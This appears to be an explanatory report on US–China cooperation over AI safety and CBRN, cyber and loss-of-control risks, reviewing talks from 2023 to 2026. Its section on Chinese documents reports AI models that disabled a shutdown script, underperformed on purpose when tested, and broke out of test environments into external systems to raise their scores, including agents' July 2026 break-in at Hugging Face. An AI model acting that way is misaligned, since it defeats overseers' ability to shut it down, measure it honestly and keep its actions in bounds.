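# US–China cooperation on AI safety and CBRN risks, and whether an AI incident would advance it

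## The question and the terms it uses

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and compete over them as a source of economic and military power. Officials in both countries say they fear terrorists using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, AI-driven hacking of power grids and banks, and AI systems slipping out of human control. Diplomats, researchers and company executives disagree about whether the two governments could do anything together about these dangers. A recurring view is that the two governments will do little but talk until an AI system causes serious harm.

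### Why these two countries

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. American and Chinese labs develop and run the vast majority of the top models, and the most powerful clusters of AI chips are mostly in those two countries, as Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists. The American models lead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on it and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

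How much time those points represent depends on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days such models took to match scores the leading American models had already reached, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of up to nine months. Part of the dispute over the gap concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of distilling American models without permission, and that China called the charge groundless.

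China also matters because its developers mostly publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), while most leading American developers keep theirs private. Anyone can run or alter such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. The best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, an American rival to China's Kimi, was 177 days behind. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made 41 percent of the models that users download from Hugging Face, the largest Western platform for sharing models, even though China bans the site. If only one of the two countries requires safeguards, a terrorist can turn to the other country's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

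Hostile states have worked together on dangerous technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why they do so. Some dangers cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Sometimes the leader gains by making its rival safer. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. And sometimes each side wants to avoid a misreading. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, was meant to prevent this. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also cites the Cold War, when the two blocs shared an interest in preventing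 human annihilation.

But cooperation also has risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety work can make a rival's models more capable, expose secrets, or give a dishonest partner the chance to plant a backdoor. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) points out that restraint is rational for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. There is little such confidence. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees such talks as a way to get American technology.

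### Four dangers

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials; some sources add explosives and write CBRNe. The concern here is non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government, such as terrorists or criminals. The danger depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. The two governments' interests coincide on this danger. Even McGuire, who doubts China's good faith on almost everything else, writes that a biological weapon made with AI by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, which describes what the talks could cover, the former US diplomat Kimmel also lists CBRNe and non-state actors among the topics where interests generally align. The nuclear security organisation NTI says both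 countries share an interest in keeping nuclear and radiological material from terrorists.

The disagreement is over remedies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models would be one obvious step against misuse, but that China would see American pressure for it as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

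Whether the US and China share an interest in preventing an AI-enabled cyberattack depends largely on who the attacker is. Neither government wants criminals or a rogue AI agent to shut down its hospitals or power grid. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that an attack that stopped a large part of China's manufacturing would have effects worldwide. Yang and Zhang argue in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war") that attack and defence are so unequal in cyber conflict that even the country with the best models stays exposed, which gives both sides a strong motive to refrain from attacking each other's critical infrastructure. The two governments' interests conflict when the attacker is one of them, because each expects the other to use AI for hacking and espionage.

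These cases are hard to tell apart. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, and whether a government was behind it. Yang and Zhang warn that a state under attack may be unable to tell whether the harm was deliberate. Chan notes in the Brookings essays that a non-state actor can make an attack seem to come from another country.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In principle, the two countries' interests coincide, since neither wants autonomous systems to hack its companies by accident (Chan 2026, *China is scared of AI*). They differ on how near the danger is. Leading American companies are trying to use AI to build better AI, and some of their leaders think the process could soon outrun human control. Chinese companies have less computing power and, on Chan's account, believe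 that moment is a long way off. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has publicly wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the type of risk that Americans debate. Slowing development would be the most direct remedy, but CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Chinese leaders and many senior American officials reject the idea, each side mindful of the other.

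Among the dangers of AI, the two countries' interests conflict most over its use in military and nuclear decisions. Each side wants the advantages of military AI and fears the other having them. The exception is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 should stay under human control. McGuire thinks this is probably the only exception, because there is no other military capability for which the two countries would willingly give up the benefits of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander draw a more hopeful lesson from the same statement. Each government adopted a restraint it favoured anyway, and neither made its own conduct depend on the other's, so they think the two could reach similar understandings on other risks without bargaining. The two readings are compatible, but the second applies only where each side gives up little by restraining itself.

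### Five levels of cooperation

Official dialogue means talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, such as the series that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. Track II talks can help prepare for government action but cannot commit governments to it, so the scale below includes only government actions.

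1. Joint statement. The governments declare a shared view. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI for good, without undertaking any joint work.
2. Regular dialogue. Officials meet repeatedly on a set topic. The United States and China held military, law enforcement and climate talks of this kind until China suspended a number of them in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.
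3. Working incident channel. An AI incident is an event in which the failure, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. An incident channel is an agreed line, with named contacts and procedures, through which one government tells the other about such an event; the press calls it a hotline. The model is the line that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963.
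4. Exchange of test methods or results. Governments show one another how they test models, or what they found. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.
5. Limits that each side can check. The governments accept constraints and a means of verifying them. Late in the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's underground nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped to bring a treaty limiting the size of such tests into force.

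Level 3 requires a "working" line, so a line that one side leaves unanswered does not qualify, and neither does a plan for one. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach the Chinese defence minister on a crisis telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, Kimmel recalls. In September 2026 the two governments announced a plan for a line as part of what Washington calls the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's term for AI since that month.) In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

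The levels run roughly from easiest to hardest, though the order is not strict. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings at which experts compare methods of testing models, with no negotiated limits. This would combine level 2 with level 4 and leave level 5 for much later, if ever. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can study methods of verification together more safely than evaluate models together, so some of the groundwork for level 5 may be easier than level 4. Tests for CBRN and hacking abilities are especially hard to share because they touch on national security secrets. Accepting verified limits would be harder than studying how to verify them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China, "We don't have trust and we can't verify", in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

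### The claim and its three versions

A warning shot is an event, short of global catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger plain to governments and the public. McGuire illustrates what one might do with the example of US–Soviet nuclear talks, which in this account produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months after the crisis, the two countries signed the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have had no such experience. One option for the United States would therefore be to wait for a comparable AI crisis that compels Beijing to put safety ahead of catching up.

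The view that it takes an incident to get more than talk conflates three claims: that a serious incident makes concrete cooperation likelier, that it is necessary, and that it is enough. "Concrete" means level 3 or above. Statements and dialogues don't qualify because they require little of either government, and both governments may have reasons to want to talk but do nothing, as Kimmel warns.

If incidents make cooperation more likely, the two governments should move up the scale faster after incidents than in quiet periods, and officials should cite the incident as their reason. Incidents that led to silence, or to accusations and broken-off talks, would count against this version. The September talks complicate the test because they had more than one possible cause. Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.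 MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the dialogue to Anthropic's April announcement that its model Mythos had found unknown software flaws. The announcement demonstrated what a model could do and was not an incident under the definition above.

The claim that an incident is necessary is easier to refute. It would take only one case in which rivals reached level 3 or higher on a comparable danger without a prior disaster or near-disaster. A long record of talks that failed until a shock came would support the claim. McGuire does not claim that an incident is necessary. McGuire's article recommends tightening export controls until the American lead is so wide that China has reason to negotiate, and it treats waiting for a catastrophe as a gamble. The Wire China's article rejects the claim for open-weight models in particular, arguing that officials should be able to agree without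 a "Chernobyl Moment".

The answer may also depend on the level of cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which a warning shot leads Washington and Beijing to restrict the size of new training runs, with verification. An incident could be necessary for an agreement that ambitious but not for setting up a telephone line between the two governments.

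An incident would be enough only if it brought about concrete cooperation regardless of what else was happening between the two countries. A serious incident that produced no cooperation would count against the "enough" version, and a run of serious incidents that each produced some would support it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build AI, predicts that a warning shot alone would change little. In its model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm doesn't affect either side's choice between deploying first and following. Only a change in what the players stand to gain or lose would slow them. Defenders of the "enough" version can answer each failure by saying the incident was too small, but that answer is fair only if they say in advance how large an incident has to be and what level of cooperation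 they expect it to produce.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three versions. The diplomatic record and official documents show what the governments have agreed and what they say they fear, while tests of models show how real the CBRN danger is. Surveys of negotiators and game theory provide predictions, and past crises between rivals provide precedents. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the closest thing to a direct test, but there are few of them, and for larger incidents the only evidence is scenarios.

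## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

American and Chinese officials have confirmed two government meetings devoted to AI, one in Geneva in 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The two countries' presidents have also made a few shared commitments and agreed to set up an incident channel. Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from readouts, the short accounts that each government publishes after a meeting. Readouts show what a government will commit to in public, but not whether it intends to keep its word or what officials told each other in private.

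### The Biden talks, 2023 and 2024

President Biden and President Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The White House said the talks would address AI safety and the risks of advanced systems, while China announced a dialogue on AI in general. The agreement was a joint position (level 1) with a promise of dialogue (level 2).

The two governments held one round of the dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, where officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both signalled that they wanted to continue. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese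 objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office, so the Geneva talks never became the regular dialogue that level 2 requires.

The most specific commitment of the period came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. It belongs at level 1 because neither government offered the other any way to check compliance, even though it concerns a limit on conduct, which might suggest level 5.

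No serious AI incident preceded these agreements. This is weak evidence against the claim that incidents are necessary, because the claim is about cooperation at level 3 and above, and none of these agreements reached that level.

The two presidents had agreed to the dialogue, but it lapsed after the US administration changed. One official of the outgoing administration recalled urging Trump's team to take it up, but said they "didn't seem particularly interested", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

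### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 to settle a trade truce, and AI safety was marginal. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI as one of several fields where the countries could cooperate, but the meeting produced no AI commitment and is not placed on the scale. Under the truce, Washington suspended its higher tariffs until 10 November 2026, as Fox Business reported in *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. It also delayed enforcement of an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until the same date, so it had already treated a control on technology exports as something it could trade.

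The White House changed its mind about AI talks in the spring of 2026. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing that May, American and Chinese officials quietly explored reviving talks about an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes this to shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. A senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those the two countries already had in other areas.

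The agreement on a dialogue and the idea of an emergency line both came before AI agents broke into companies' systems that summer. The break-ins may still have sped up the creation of the line.

On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but mentioned no emergency line or particular danger. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a worry of both countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on non-state actors. That is the closest the Beijing summit came to addressing CBRN risks, and the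 AI commitments the two governments published in September contain no such protocol. The summit therefore counts as level 1, again with a promise of level 2.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials met four months later, in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Bessent led the US side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned session as the first official talks between the two countries devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office.

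Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents and wanted a shared view of "common goals and common threats". The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said American export controls had not been on the AI agenda. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI but gave no details, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

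After Xi's summit with Trump in Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage of the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
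|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Subject | Views on risks and benefits related to SI | Views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

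The two governments' wording is so close that officials must have negotiated it together. The differences are small. The White House also announced that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Beijing kept writing "AI". One government wrote "by November", which is looser than the other's "in November". The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting that month, whereas the Chinese phrase appears in a sentence about the dialogue.

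More importantly, neither passage defines an incident or names the officials who would answer a call. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, pointed out that the channel had no start date and that nobody had specified what information each side would share. Without those details, the governments had a plan for level 3.

CBRN weapons, hacking and non-state actors are missing too. Xi came closest to the subject when he proposed in conversation with Trump that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Journalists covering the talks do list biological weapons among the shared dangers. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer in The Straits Times, mentions people using AI to help build them. But no text on AI that the two governments have agreed commits them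 to address that danger. Officials could have discussed it at length in New York without putting it in writing.

According to the sixth item on Xinhua's list, American and Chinese police had recently worked together to solve several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. So the two governments can run joint operations against private criminals who handle dangerous chemicals, whereas on AI they had agreed to exchange views.

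The presidents also described the AI discussion differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In the Chinese account of the talks, he also said they should draw on each other's strengths in AI and stop guarding against each other (Hindustan Times, *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). An American official could interpret that as a request to relax export controls.

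### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and said they had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents. The speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is the clearest American statement of intent to reach level 4.

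Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements.

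The two versions differ a great deal in practice. The one covering "any military decisions" would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the one covering "major" operations might leave that drone free to act once a commander had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"), a Czech news report, asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. The American administration has not answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

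Beijing's account is even vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry named no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

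The 2024 nuclear commitment is still formally firmer than the Shenzhen understanding. It covers only one decision, but both presidents endorsed it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but it rests on an American minister's account of a private conversation. It barely reaches level 1, a joint statement, because that requires both governments to state the same thing.

Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin did issue a declaration on nuclear weapons that day, stating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. All three governments published similar versions, differing mainly in the order of names, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). The declaration is relevant to the N in CBRN, but it concerns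 states' arsenals and proliferation and does not mention AI. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Trump said after Shenzhen that the two presidents agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. He had also said in a speech at the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A telephone line or a shared testing method could be consistent with both remarks, but a verified limit on AI development could not.

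Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that military AI mistakes would keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao wanted the two sides to work through concrete scenarios of AI error first. The Shenzhen understanding came without such a catastrophe, but it contains too little to prove Liao wrong.

### The meeting due on 27 November

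Both governments had announced another exchange for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to open"), in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as the 27th and reported that both sides had confirmed it. Officials were settling the agenda and the list of participants in person and online. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The photo accompanied Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), which proposed that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system.

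It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no results are known. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published a readout, and there seem to be no press reports of a session that day.

The officials may have postponed the 27 November meeting, or held it without announcing it. Washington may also regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, which its looser wording would allow. The silence looks like a bad sign because in September Bessent described the New York session to reporters the same day, and the Chinese ministry confirmed it four days later. If officials did meet on 27 November, they probably had little they wanted to announce. Neither government has confirmed a second session, so level 2 is still only a promise.

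The incident channel is no further along. In an explainer published in The Straits Times before Shenzhen, AFP expected Trump and Xi to try to bring the channel closer to completion. It quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". Neither government has since announced contacts, procedures or an opening date, and there is no public evidence that the channel works.

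The two militaries have had similar trouble concluding a memorandum on crisis communication. Xinhua's September list included a promise to conclude it "as soon as possible". Defence officials met for two days in Washington at the start of November to discuss crisis communication, and naval and air officers met in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th to discuss unsafe encounters. But progress on the memorandum has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The militaries have years of practice at such talks, and an AI line has to start with less experience.

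### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

Diplomats and security officials held the Geneva talks, but in 2026 tariff negotiators took over. In May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* had named Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng as the leads for trade. China's Commerce Ministry placed the first AI dialogue "under" the trade consultation mechanism. Its statement, carried by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, named He and Bessent as the two leads. UDN reported that preparations for the November session were handled through the same mechanism.

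There are good reasons for this. The trade mechanism meets often (the New York round was its eighth), and the officials who lead it have direct access to the two presidents. Both governments want its economic results, so neither will readily abandon the talks. It has also dealt with security issues before. The tariff deal described in the White House fact sheet of May 2025 included a promise to act against fentanyl and its precursor chemicals, and by September 2026 the two governments were reporting joint drug arrests. The tariff talks evidently did not prevent those arrests, though they may not have caused them.

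The drawback is that an AI dialogue in the trade channel depends on the trade relationship. If the truce collapses, the officials who would have discussed AI will be busy with trade retaliation. Greer could keep chip controls off the AI agenda in New York, but the Chinese negotiators raise their economic complaints with the same people, and the Busan truce had already opened an export rule to negotiation. China could ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety, or Washington could withhold cooperation to win trade concessions. The AI items in the September texts contain no such condition, though outsiders would not be able to see a private one.

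Expertise is another problem, because a treasury does not test models for biological uplift or investigate a hacked power grid. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, published by Asia Society, a New York-based organisation that studies US–Asia relations, argues that political will fails without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without them, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". The paper still considers mistrust and rivalry the fundamental obstacles, and uses weak bureaucracies to explain why cooperation can fail even when leaders want it. It also stresses the turnover of American officials every four years, which fits the fate of the Geneva dialogue.

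Under this arrangement, the only public account of a US–China commitment on military AI comes from the US Treasury secretary, while the two militaries negotiate their own crisis memorandum separately. UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展* ("Mainland scholar: US wants AI dialogue to delay China's development") reported that a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US military research organisation, had argued in September that the military talks should cover AI too, especially its use in nuclear command. The researcher was speaking at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing.

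### Accusations, chips and the truce

Relations over AI worsened while the two governments were arranging the talks. The United States made its distillation charges on 8 September, twelve days before the New York session, and Beijing promised to retaliate if Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. American officials still wanted the subject discussed. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the Washington summit's agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. Neither list of results mentions distillation.

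Many in China doubted the motive for the talks. At the Xiangshan Forum Wu Xinbo, head of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Washington hoped to use an AI dialogue as another way to delay China's progress and that China "must be very careful". But Wu thought the two countries should talk about shared risks and consider drawing up rules, since by Wu's estimate they hold 90 percent of the world's AI capability. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. Treasury Secretary Bessent had given them some grounds for this view by warning, shortly before the New York session, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

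Both governments suspected that calls to slow AI development were meant to help the other country. In September the heads of several American AI companies asked for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ChinaTechNews reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Level 5 has little chance while both governments hold these suspicions, at least for limits on development. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier to approve talks.

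On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without buying the hardware. The summit went ahead, and Bessent said afterwards that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American labs should keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

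Neither the distillation charges nor the chip rule stopped the governments from meeting, but their effect on what the governments would agree to is harder to judge. Exchanging test methods would show a rival how to find a model's dangerous abilities, and the American officials who would have to approve that had just accused Chinese firms of copying American models.

The trade truce is a more immediate worry. Its main American terms ran to 10 November 2026. Xinhua's September list included an extension of the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur consultations, where negotiators had prepared the truce. But Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, still described the truce's future as undecided after Shenzhen and expected the decision to be left to the next meeting between Trump and Xi. They will meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts on about $30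 billion of goods from each side are also on hold until then. Neither government has announced an AI item for Miami.

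## Which AI dangers each government names in its own documents

US and Chinese officials have named the same main dangers in writing: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, and AI systems that escape human control. China's list is longer and includes other countries' export controls. Many of these documents are only advisory, and neither country gives outside inspectors a standing right to examine a frontier model during training.

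### Chinese documents

China's main list of AI dangers is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has published a version every September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), a notice on the state news agency's website. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to the second version.

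*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from China's TC260 committee, covered the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks and concedes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported the same year that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology.

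Loss of control has been in the framework from the start. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 version covered the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 version is much more concrete. In it, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that this could outrun human control. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores.

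That last case closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company. If it is the same case, the incident reached Chinese policy guidance within about two months. But the danger had already been on the list for two years, so the incident added an example of an existing concern.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering the risk of AI catastrophes. The grouping with earthquakes supports that conclusion, but the entry alone doesn't show which AI incidents officials have in mind.

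In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures "to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, notes that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI. Lu leaves open whether the new emphasis is strategic or opportunistic.

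### American documents

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is mainly about winning the AI race, but it recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It assigns this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in partnership with developers. It also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, funding research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI.

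President Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) summarises their concerns as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use. Xiao, a deputy director at Tsinghua University's security studies centre, says the documents promote frontier model evaluations and close cooperation between government and companies.

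Two US states have gone further in their laws. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law names assistance with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

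| Text | Force |
|---|---|
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Advises developers, deployers and users |
| China: National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Guides the authorities' own preparations |
| China: Xi's speech (July 2026) | Sets political direction |
| China: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | Bind companies that offer AI services to the public |
| US: AI Action Plan (2025) | Recommends steps to federal agencies |
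| US: executive order and memorandum (June 2026) | Direct federal agencies |
| US: California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Binds large frontier developers |

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is not compulsory, but regulators can use it to judge companies, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding laws. China may be moving towards binding rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for them, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

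### Who may inspect a model, and when

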